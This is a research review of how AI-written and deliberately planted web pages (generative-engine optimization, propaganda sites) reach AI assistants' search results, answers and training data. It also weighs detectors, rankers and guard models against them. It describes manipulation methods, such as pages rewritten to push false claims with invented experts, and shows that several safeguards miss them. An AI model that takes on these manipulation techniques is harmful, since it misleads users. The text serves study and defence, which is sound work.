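In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages they could read, their detector flagged about 16% as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). These figures are probably underestimates, because the detector missed 31% of 105 test articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

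*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) found a much higher figure for ChatGPT, classifying 38.9% of the pages it cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for recommendations, such as the best restaurants in a city. In January, the share was 41% for those questions and 21% for questions asking for general advice. The two studies used different detectors, but their different subjects probably explain much of the gap between their results, since official sources cover health and politics far better than they cover restaurants.

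Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on their visibility in AI answers. Graphite had earlier suggested that AI-generated articles stopped becoming more common because they do badly in search, and had reported that they largely do not appear in ChatGPT. The newer result is hard to reconcile with that earlier work.

These percentages show that assistants now routinely read text written by other models or by earlier versions of themselves. They don't measure contamination, because most AI-written pages have nothing to do with planted claims, and a person can write a planted page by hand.

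### Model collapse and the human text that prevents it

The first studies of this kind of feedback were about model training. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. Druck and Smith use a die to explain why this happens. Ten rolls of a fair die may include no 2. If someone makes a new die that matches those ten rolls, it can never show a 2, and the next set of rolls may lose another number. A language model also learns from a limited sample, so rare words and facts disappear first.

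The original experiments mostly replaced human text with model text at each step, but developers can instead keep the human text and add model text to it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that this limits how far a model can drift, and experiments on several kinds of model support the result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable only when models train exclusively on synthetic data, although it warns that even a small synthetic share can cause some degradation.

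This seems to conflict with "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. But a model can stop improving without getting worse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that accumulating data prevents collapse but does not make successive models better. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) instead studies adding fresh human data at every step, and which mixture gives the smallest long-run error.

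Most remedies require knowledge that a developer using web data may lack. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that these remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels marking what is correct. A developer can save a human-written archive from 2021, but it will contain nothing about a product launched in 2026.

### When AI pages fill the search results

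The same feedback can happen through search, without any retraining. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation that added models' answers to the collection the models searched and repeated this for ten rounds. AI text came to rank above human text. Retrieval improved at first, but between the first round and the last, the chance of finding a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth. The accuracy of the models' final answers hardly changed.

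In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the search company Naver tested newer models. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages from Google for each. They then added AI-written pages one at a time until there were 20 for every ten originals, or 67% of the pool. In one test, the added pages were search-optimized articles a model had written by combining the original results. In the other, a model wrote pages and replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones.

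They compared a keyword ranker with one that uses a language model to judge relevance.

| Added pages | Ranker | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimized | Keyword | 81% | 87% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Search-optimized | Model-based | 80% | 82% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| False | Keyword | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| False | Model-based | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

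The optimized AI pages took over the results while accuracy stayed near 68–70%. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because someone who tracked only accuracy would miss the loss of independent sources. Accuracy held up because the AI pages were more likely to contain the correct answer. A model acting as judge found it in 67% of them, compared with 52% of the originals.

The test with false pages was easy, which may explain why the results look reassuring, especially for the model-based ranker. The optimized pages contained important keywords from the original results, but the false pages were written without reference to those results, so the rankers may have rejected them as a poor match regardless of what they claimed. The experiment did not include false claims in well-optimized pages, which is what a vendor would publish. The judge also found the correct answer in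 38% of the "false" pages.

The study also tests only part of the loop, because its AI pages came from a fixed set of search results and no answer went back into the pool.

### Models that cite themselves

*RAG Collapse* tests what happens when a model's own answers become available to it as sources. Druck and Smith started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question, and had a model read them and answer the question ten times. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. The researchers made these available as sources and asked the question again. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

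Answers to questions asking for recommendations counted as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same products, people or places. For general advice, every pair of answers compared had to be paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of simulations ended in collapse. About 8% had started that way, before the model read any of its own articles. The table shows the results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Chat, under three designs.

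| Design | What changes in each round | Recommendations collapsed at end | General advice collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replace every source | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One of its articles replaces one source | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One article joins the pool, and a search selects passages | 77% | 75% |

In the second design, 23% of recommendation questions had collapsed after a single replacement. The cause seems to be that models strongly favor their own work. At that point, models cited their own article 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. The model's articles answered the question more directly, but among pages that a judge rated equally high for directness, organization and relevance, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%. After adjusting for eight measures of quality, Druck and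 Smith put the advantage at 26 percentage points. They couldn't tell whether the models were recognizing their own style or just agreeing with their own conclusions.

Chance partly determined which items survived. When asked for the best Twitch streamers, the model at first named xQc in half of its answers and Ninja frequently. Five rounds later, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different names survived. Still, items that appeared in few of the ten initial answers usually vanished, while those in all ten dropped out only 7–10% of the time.

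The same convergence could affect planted content, although the study did not plant any. If a vendor got a product into one answer in ten, it would probably disappear as answers converged. A planted product that already appears in most answers could become permanent, and rivals that were not planted could drop out.

The simulations exaggerate the danger in one important respect, because they include no new human writing. On the real web, people would keep publishing reviews of new restaurants and streamers. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have required many more assumptions, but fresh human text prevents collapse in training and may do the same in search. The simulations also assume that somebody publishes an article answering the exact question, based on the same model's answer. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes Graphite's commercial interest and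 says the study does not prove that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI told Axios that it is constantly refining its search indexing and ranking.

Real feedback could also be harder to detect than in the simulations. If a critic asks ChatGPT for the best films of the year and writes up its list in her own words, an AI detector would not flag the article.

### Losing variety is different from gaining errors

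In these simulations, collapse means that answers agree, which is often what users want. Everyone who asks when a shop closes, for example, should get the same answer. Even restaurant recommendations, where variety is useful, can narrow without becoming false. To show that contamination feeds on itself, a study has to track false claims rather than agreement.

On the web as a whole, the evidence so far points to lost variety. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. On a measure of similarity in meaning, AI-written pages scored 33% higher than human-written pages, and they were much more cheerful. But months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27), although about 75% of the Americans surveyed believed that errors were becoming more common. With only 33 months of data, the study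 could have missed a small increase, and an average across the web can't show whether errors increased on the few subjects that somebody has targeted.

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) is the closest test of the loop for falsehoods. Four models wrote short articles for a small online community on 12 factual questions, such as where NASA had held a briefing. In every round, the models received six items with a false version and two with the true one. From the third round, the experiment split into two branches. In one, the models also read the community's two previous articles. In the other, they read outside material in place of those articles, most of it false. Each branch had 96 articles in the fifth and final round.

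| Final-round articles | With outside material | With recycled articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Endorse the true version | 25 | 22 |

Recycling therefore made false claims appear more often, by 7.3 percentage points, but made articles endorse them less often, by 8.3 points. The writers turned assertions into reports of what others were saying. For example, an article might state that most community posts placed the NASA briefing in Houston, without adding that it took place in Washington. Such an article is worded more cautiously than its sources, but it still passes the whole false claim to the next writer.

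The effect is small and uneven. Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi. False items outnumbered true ones three to one from the start, so nearly every article mentioned the false claim anyway. The experiment does not show whether a rare falsehood would become common.

Liu then removed the false detail from some of the recycled articles, for example by changing "Houston" to "one location", and left everything else as it was. This made almost no difference, because the writers could still find the detail in the outside material. On the 12 main questions, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the recycled articles were unedited, compared with 36 when some were edited.

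### What re-publication would do to the total

A small model shows why even modest feedback could matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let c(t) be the percentage of pages on some subject that carry planted claims in month t. Each month, sponsors add a percentage points of new contamination. A fraction r of the existing contamination disappears through deletion, blocking or correction, and other people re-publish a fraction f of it. Then:

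c(t+1) = (1 − r + f) c(t) + a

The level stops changing when c(t+1) equals c(t). Putting the same c on both sides gives (r − f)c = a, so if f is below r, contamination settles at:

c = a / (r − f)

Suppose sponsors add 0.2 percentage points of contamination a month and a tenth of the total disappears each month (r = 0.10). Without re-publication, the level settles at 0.2 / 0.10 = 2%. If people re-publish 5% of it each month (f = 0.05), the level settles at 0.2 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 4%, even though sponsors add no more than before. The last column shows how long contamination would take to fall by half if sponsors stopped adding to it.

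| Re-published each month (f) | Level at which contamination settles | Time to halve after planting stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7 months |
| 0.05 | 4% | 14 months |
| 0.08 | 10% | 34 months |
| 0.09 | 20% | 69 months |

The closer f is to r, the more each further increase in f raises the level at which the total settles. If f equals r, the total keeps rising without limit as long as sponsors keep planting. If f exceeds r, the total grows even after they stop, until something outside the model limits it, such as a shortage of people willing to repeat the claim.

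Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, derive a similar condition from a more elaborate model, in which people pass information to one another and AI systems retrain on that information. Errors die down only if a single amplification factor, which combines sharing, checking and reliance on AI, is below one. In the simpler model, that factor is 1 − r + f. Their result is also purely theoretical, and they do not estimate the factor for the real web.

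Nobody has measured f for planted claims. The share of AI-written pages can't be used as an estimate, because f counts only pages that repeat a planted claim. It is also hard to separate f from a. When a Wikipedia editor cites a Pravda site, the edit adds to f if the editor acted in good faith and to a if the editor works for the network, but the edit may look identical in both cases.

The effect would be hard to detect in a short study. In this example, contamination starting from zero would reach 1.4% after a year without re-publication and 1.8% with f at 0.05, a difference that ordinary variation in search results could easily hide. A better test would begin when a campaign ends. Researchers could follow a distinctive false detail, such as an invented specification, and count each month how many new pages by unconnected authors repeat it and how many old ones disappear.

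## Are AI answers becoming less reliable because of it?

No published study yet shows that planted content has made AI answers less reliable over time. The usual evidence for a decline is a series of audits by NewsGuard, which announced in 2025 that chatbots' rate of false claims had almost doubled in a year. NewsGuard's data do show that rise, but the audits can't show whether the chatbots got worse or the questions got harder, and newer systems have done better in several other tests.

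### NewsGuard's monitor

In each round, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from the news and prompts the leading chatbots with each one in three ways, which produces about 300 answers. The prompt styles and scoring are the same as in its Pravda audit. The table shows eight rounds, starting with the first, which MediaPost reported in *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* (2024).

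| Round | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | – | – |

The doubling in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) comes from comparing August 2025 with August 2024, which has the lowest false-claim rate in the table. A July-to-July comparison would have shown a fall from 30% to 20%. The rate also jumped from 27% in NewsGuard's *November 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) to 40% in the December edition, and neither the chatbots nor the web is likely to have changed that much in a month.

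However, every round uses new claims because analysts test them in the month they spread, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. With only ten claims per round, one that fools most of the chatbots can raise the overall rate by several points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggested that July's low rate might reflect fewer fast-moving stories that month.

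According to *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), the false claim that chatbots repeated most in June 2025 was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. Six of 11 chatbots confirmed it. Established news outlets, including The Telegraph, had also carried the story, so blocking propaganda sites would not have kept it from the chatbots.

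NewsGuard's published rates go up and down without a steady trend. The January 2026 rate in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is close to the June 2025 rate. The latest round, in May 2026, covered 11 chatbots and ten claims, but NewsGuard gives the results only to readers who fill in a form.

### Why refusing less raises the false-claim rate

Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots gained web search and stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard calls this a trade-off, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how much it matters.

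In August 2024, chatbots gave a definite answer to 69% of prompts and a false answer to 18%, so about 26% of their definite answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, the false-claim rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. Refusing less can therefore account for about 8 points of the 17-point increase, even if chatbots were no worse at judging claims and the web contained no more manipulated content.

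Answering prompts they used to refuse could account for the whole increase in chatbots' wrong answers if those prompts were the harder ones. This is plausible, because a chatbot without search has no information about last week's rumour and so has good reason to decline. Once it can search, it finds whatever people have published about the rumour, which at first may mostly repeat it. Chatbots would have to get 55% of the formerly refused prompts wrong to produce the whole increase. The claims also changed between the two rounds, so nobody can check this against the data.

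Whether the chatbots got worse also depends on whether refusals count as failures. NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts false claims and non-responses together, and it fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. The NewsGuard (2025) press release nevertheless had "average fail rate doubles" in its headline. A reader who believes a false answer is worse off than one who gets no answer, so the rise in false claims is still bad, but it isn't evidence of more contamination.

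### More accurate answers, but weaker links

AI answers have mostly improved in tests that repeat a comparable task. In 2025, the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reported that in the BBC's results alone, the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study. Across all the broadcasters in the newer study, the figure was 45%, and poor sourcing was the most common cause.

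Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four chatbots scored above 90%, whereas the best systems in earlier tests of this kind reached about 70–80%. Scores fell by 16–17 points on average when the researchers removed the answer options. Turning off web search lowered accuracy more, from 89–97% to 51–61%. For ordinary news, search prevents far more errors than it introduces. But BBC stories are easy to find online, and few people have a reason to plant conflicting versions of their routine details.

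The AI company Oumi came closer to measuring a trend. At the request of The New York Times, it asked Google the same factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved its AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that readers could not fully verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%.

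An unsupported statement may still be true, and Oumi's test was strict. It compared each answer with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page did not count. By this standard, a third of the individual claims in Gemini 3's answers lacked support, while researchers at Washington University in St. Louis put the figure for AI Overviews at about one in nine. Google also objects that Oumi's questions, from a benchmark called SimpleQA, are unlike what people ask. Most are obscure trivia questions whose answers nobody has a reason to manipulate, so scores on them could improve while answers about food supplements get worse.

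NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did use targeted subjects. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots about each, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than both the chatbots and the results, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time.

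The chatbots linked to state-controlled sites about as often as the search engines did, so they did better because of how they handled such sources, not because they avoided them. When asked about a Taiwanese petition, for example, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did, though a shortage of reliable pages could explain both the citations and the failures. The 75% cannot be compared with the monitor's 65% from August 2025, because NPR used no malign prompts and scored the answers differently.

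### What a long-run measurement would need

To attribute a decline in reliability to planted pages, researchers have to rule out other changes that could have caused it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, developed much of the method for this, though they measured citations, not accuracy. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same 651 questions about American home internet services every day for 90 days. They also reran the questions in a way that showed which searches each system ran and which pages it found, and questioned the models with search turned off.

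Fixed questions matter because the cited pages change quickly even when nothing is wrong. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. They found that 40% of the variation between pages was unchanged after two weeks, and only 14% after ten weeks. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated searches for 2,000 questions after about three months. The top three pages overlapped by only 47% and 40% on two sets of questions, but the paper's system for judging answers kept its error rate below its preset limit. The new pages were similar in quality to the ones they replaced.

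The chatbots themselves also change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested chatbots daily for a month, requesting the same ratings each time. Mistral's ratings drifted much further than the others', mostly because of one change to its system in the middle of the month. Daily tests showed when that change happened, while tests only at the start and end of the month would have shown only that the ratings differed. Each question also needs several runs per session because answers vary by chance. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the variation between repeated runs on one collection of documents with the variation between two collections.

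Running every question with search on and off would help show whether an error came from a retrieved page or from training. Citations alone cannot show this, because 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions in Chen and Koudas's data had no supporting page. Some questions should also require the model to use a fact rather than state it, because errors from training can affect answers and decisions differently.

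The study would have to save every page the assistant retrieved, including those it did not cite, and trace each to its publisher. Researchers could reasonably report how certain the tracing is by giving strict and extended counts, as Tang and colleagues did. They would also need comparison questions of similar difficulty that nobody targets. Real conversations are a good source of these, and Allaham and Diakopoulos took their health and politics questions from a public collection of 24,069 conversations. The researchers should keep some questions secret, since vendors could use a published list to decide what to write about.

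### One increase with two possible causes

Suppose that an assistant answers questions about food supplements, and that 11% of its answers are false in January and 17% in July. When it doesn't search, it often declines to answer, so few of those answers are false. The overall rate is:

False answers = (share searched × false rate with search) + (share not searched × false rate without search)

Two different histories, with invented numbers, lead to the same 17%.

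| | January | July, if the assistant searches more | July, if sponsors plant more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that use search | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| False answers, with search | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| False answers, without search | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False answers overall | 11% | 17% | 17% |

An auditor who recorded only the last row could not tell these apart. The auditor could check a log of searches to see whether the assistant had begun to search more. If it had not, the auditor would look at the saved pages to find out why searched answers got worse. If a searched answer is false 60% of the time when the assistant has retrieved a planted page and 10% of the time otherwise, a rise in false searched answers from 20% to 35% means that planted pages turned up in half of the searches instead of a fifth (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%).

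Even this could result from a change in ranking that favoured planted pages already online. The pages' publication dates would help to distinguish such a change from new planting. Rerunning the July questions with the planted pages removed would also help, and should bring the false rate for searched answers down to about 10%. A general fault in ranking, unlike new planting, would also raise the false rate on comparison questions.

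Without any planted pages, the assistant's overall false rate would have been 7% in January and 9% in July. More searching would have caused two points of the six-point rise in the middle column even without those pages. The other four points came from more answers drawing on planted pages that already existed. A developer can therefore increase the harm from planted pages by making the assistant search more often, even if no one publishes another page.

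### Whose errors disappear in the average?

Suppose the error rate falls from 9% to 7% on 98% of questions, but rises from 10% to 40% on the 2% that somebody targets. The average error rate still falls, from 9.0% to 7.7%.

Errors can concentrate in particular languages. Suzgun and colleagues found average accuracy of 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The models understood Hindi well, but their searches often missed the original article and found an English page with different details. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the BBC's Hindi service put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Nobody planted that error, but languages with much less text online than Hindi probably have even fewer good pages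 to compete with a planted page.

Niche products have a similar problem. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with small business-software vendors and found that the models had little information about the brands. A vendor kept a stable place in the answers only when a search found evidence about it, so whoever writes that evidence has a great deal of influence, which a trivia benchmark would not detect.

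The wording of a question also affects accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to questions about American and Canadian news, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the chatbot. People who have half-read a planted story are likely to ask such questions.

Errors about breaking news are concentrated in short periods. An assistant might repeat a rumour for the two days when most people ask about it and be right for the rest of the month. An auditor who tests it once, three weeks later, will miss the error. Fact checks don't always stop assistants from repeating false claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it had written about them. A long-run study should therefore test new claims within hours and weight the results by when people ask,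 while keeping its fixed questions to measure the trend.

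## Which technical defences work?

Planted content passes through several companies' systems before it reaches an answer, and each company can try to stop it. Researchers have built detectors that do well in laboratory tests, mostly against the kinds of text they were designed to catch. There is less evidence about the measures that companies already use.

### Limits on posting

A platform can require a phone number, cap how many articles a new account may publish, or hide the account's posts until it has some history. These limits make bulk posting more expensive than it is now, when a vendor may charge only about a dollar a post. Capping articles from accounts without readers would also restrict many of the Chinese vendors' accounts on Bilibili, without anyone having to judge the articles.

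Posting limits don't affect sponsors who run their own websites, as the Pravda network does. They also can't stop a single well-placed comment, which was enough to mislead research agents in simulations. Much of the burden falls on honest newcomers, because their accounts look like a vendor's fresh accounts. Websites that charge to carry promotional articles have little reason to impose limits, because they would lose income.

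### Removal from search results

Google used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly", according to Search Engine Land. In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says it was already enforcing the rule. Sites that break it may rank lower or disappear from results. Google finds violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and since April 2026 it may also penalize a site after a report from the public, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*.

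Several of Google's older spam rules apply well to what GEO vendors do. One prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or an AI writes them. Its examples include running several sites to hide the scale of the operation. But these rules depend on the publisher's purpose, which is rarely clear from the page. Another rule covers outsiders who place content on an established site to exploit its ranking. It exempts press-release services and sites built for user posts, although both can carry planted content. Google's other spam rules still apply to them. In August 2026 Google softened this rule in the European Economic Area, where it may now rank the offending pages separately from the host site instead of penalizing them.

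Removing a page can also remove useful material, such as the honest comments in a long Reddit thread where someone has added a false recommendation. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on the difficulty of enforcing the policy at the source. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so other assistants may still cite a page that Google has removed.

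Most of the evidence that Google's measures work comes from one search consultant, Lily Ray. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she collected AI Overviews for 100 questions about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. These Overviews cited 323 listicles that companies had published to promote themselves, but in 224 cases (69%) the answer did not recommend the company, and it often recommended competitors named in the listicle. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later analysis in which citations of such pages had fallen by 38% and 83% of the answers citing one left the company out.

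Ray infers that Google changed how it treats these pages. This is plausible, but the companies left out were mostly less well known than those recommended, and the model may always have tended to recommend better-known companies. Her 69% combines all three dates, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it can't show what the May change did. She also found that search traffic to dozens of sites with many such listicles began to fall around 20 January, which fits Google's claim that it was already enforcing the rule. Many of those sites also had mass-produced AI articles, so the listicles may not have caused the fall.

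Search engines can easily spot a company that ranks itself first, because its name is on the website. They don't have that clue when the same ranking appears on an apparently independent account. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes a recent update that seems to have targeted mass-generated articles. In October, Google's John Mueller was still saying that the company's systems would "eventually" catch up with tactics such as listicles, according to *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026).

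### Filtering training data

The filters that developers already use assess pages by style and format, so a planted comment has little effect on whether a page passes. Blocking known propaganda sites takes little effort but misses text that has spread to other sites, which includes most Chinese state media text. Removing near-identical pages would reduce campaigns that copy one article many times, but a language model can easily reword the copies.

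A more targeted filter would look for signs of GEO. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained one using a collection of 3,200 texts about health, finance, technology and travel. Of these, 2,000 are versions optimized with eight families of methods. The rest include human-written pages, the same pages after an AI had polished the grammar, and AI-written articles without any GEO. The researchers trained the detector on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when a text was optimized but stay about the same when an AI only polished it.

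The detector reached an F1 score of 0.944 on 962 texts about questions kept out of its training. F1 combines missed pages and false alarms into one measure, where 1 is perfect. The same model with ordinary training scored 0.862. On a second set of 562 new texts, 98.8% of the pages the detector flagged were optimized, and it found 89.0% of all the optimized pages.

The tests used new questions but no new optimization methods, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a new method. The detector also looks for optimization rather than falsehood, so it could flag an accurate page that a clinic had written for AI assistants and miss a false page that hadn't been optimized.

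Detectors of AI-written text are a poor substitute for a detector of optimized text. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged about 81% of the AI-written texts that nobody had optimized. The new detector flagged about 12% of such texts and about 1% of unoptimized human-written texts. The difference between these two rates matters because so much of the web is now AI-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages are optimized. At the rates in the second test, the new detector would find about 44 of them. If people had written the other 950 pages, it would wrongly flag about 10, so nearly one flag in five would be wrong. If AI had written all 950, it would wrongly flag about 111, and about seven flags in ten would be wrong.

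The same problem affects the paper's estimate for the real web. The detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini returned for real users' questions. Among pages with a usable modification date, the rate rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 16.4% for 2026. Some of that rise may come from false alarms on AI-written pages.

False alarms do relatively little harm in training, since developers discard so many pages anyway. Missed pages are the larger concern. If the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the data, as backdoor experiments suggest, a campaign could overcome a filter that catches 89% of its pages by publishing about nine times as many.

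### Ranking sources by reliability

An assistant can also rank suspicious pages lower, so that they rarely reach the model. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a system that combines this ranking with written rules for using sources. The researchers trained its ranker to put an original page above an optimized version of the same page. A language model wrote the rules by comparing answers that had resisted manipulation with answers that had not. The rules describe signs of manipulation, signs that a page is honest after all, and cases where the evidence is unclear. The assistant receives these rules with each question.

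The researchers built the system with only 36 examples. They tested it with five models on 616 sets of ten pages, with one optimized page in each set. The share of answers that used the optimized page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The system also protected against four optimization methods that were not used to build it. The table shows what each part of the system contributed with GPT-5.5. The last column compares the use of the other pages with their use when no page was optimized.

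| Defence | Answers using the optimized page | Use of other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Learned rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Trained ranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Ranker and rules | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The fixed warning mainly made the model use fewer sources of any kind. The learned rules worked much better but also reduced the use of honest pages. The ranker protected almost as well as the rules without that reduction, so a developer who needs to keep most good sources might use it alone.

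These results don't show that GEO Defender stops false claims, because the optimized pages contained none. The rewriting changed only their presentation, so the system learned to demote accurate pages for how they are written. It could therefore penalize an honest publisher who had followed common GEO advice. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than method, and neither the ranker nor the rules can detect intent.

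Judging the publisher instead of the prose would avoid some of this. Chu and colleagues also built an agent that grades the links on a page by how accountable the publisher is and whether the link still opens. With the best model, its grades matched labels based on human judgments 83% of the time. On the pages flagged as optimized, the agent gave 69% of links the lowest grade. This grading can expose a claim that rests on a chain of obscure websites, but it misses paid articles on respected sites and puts new publishers at a disadvantage. It also does little to help in a data void, where there may be no reliable page to rank first.

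### What provenance labels show

A provenance label is a record, attached to content, of who published it or which tools made and edited it. If the label is digitally signed, a reader's software can check whether anyone has altered the content or the label since signing. This check would catch a fake article presented as the BBC's.

A valid label does not show that the content is true. The seller of Orvelin could sign the blood-pressure claim with the company's real name, and the signature would prove only that the company made the claim. Labels could reveal a hidden sponsor if the twenty "independent" sites all had to identify their owner, but a voluntary system lets the seller omit the label or register the sites under twenty different names. Most honest pages have no label either, so a missing label is weak evidence that a page is dishonest.

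Labels that mark text as AI-generated have a similar limit, because AI-generated text isn't necessarily less accurate. In the experiment by the search company Naver, optimized AI pages contained the correct answer more often than the original pages. A label also has to stay with the text when it is copied and summarized. The sponsor statements on the Clock Tower X sites, for example, reach an assistant's users only if the assistant repeats them.

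### Checks while the assistant answers

After a false page has reached the model, a safeguard can still check the retrieved text or the draft answer. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested such safeguards against pages that look like ordinary articles and use GEO techniques to present a false claim, without abusive content or hidden instructions.

For each question, the researchers took five pages from Google's top results and had a language model rewrite one of them in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept the facts. The other used the same techniques to promote a false claim, citing support such as invented experts, studies or reviews. Automatic quality checks and a human review reduced 1,000 questions to 247. Three open models then answered each question with the original page, the honest rewrite or the false rewrite among their sources.

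The researchers tested three existing safeguards. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 remove retrieved passages that they classify as harmful or unsafe. NVIDIA's NeMo Self-Check prompts the model to check whether the retrieved passages support its draft answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if they don't. For comparison, the researchers built C-GEO Guard, a small model that measures how closely a passage resembles examples of eight manipulation tactics and removes close matches.

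Another model scored each answer, giving 1 if it stated the false claim outright and 0.5 if it hedged the claim or also gave the truth. The attack score is the average of these scores, so it is not the share of users who would be misled.

| Safeguard | Attack score | Passages removed, false page present | Passages removed, original pages | Change in accuracy without an attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
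| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | +0.1 |
| NeMo Self-Check (two models) | 51.1% | – | – | −3.8 |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 10.3% | 2.3% | +0.2 |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 failed because they look for a different kind of harm. A false statement about a savings account isn't abusive or dangerous in their terms, so they removed almost nothing. NeMo Self-Check has a more basic weakness, which is that a planted page does support the false answer. With one model, it blocked 12 answers based on the original pages and only 8 based on the false ones. With another, it refused 98.4% of questions even when nobody had tampered with the sources, so the table leaves that model out. (The paper's abstract says that existing safeguards reduced attack success by at most 5.7% in relative terms, but NeMo managed 9.1%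 on the two remaining models.)

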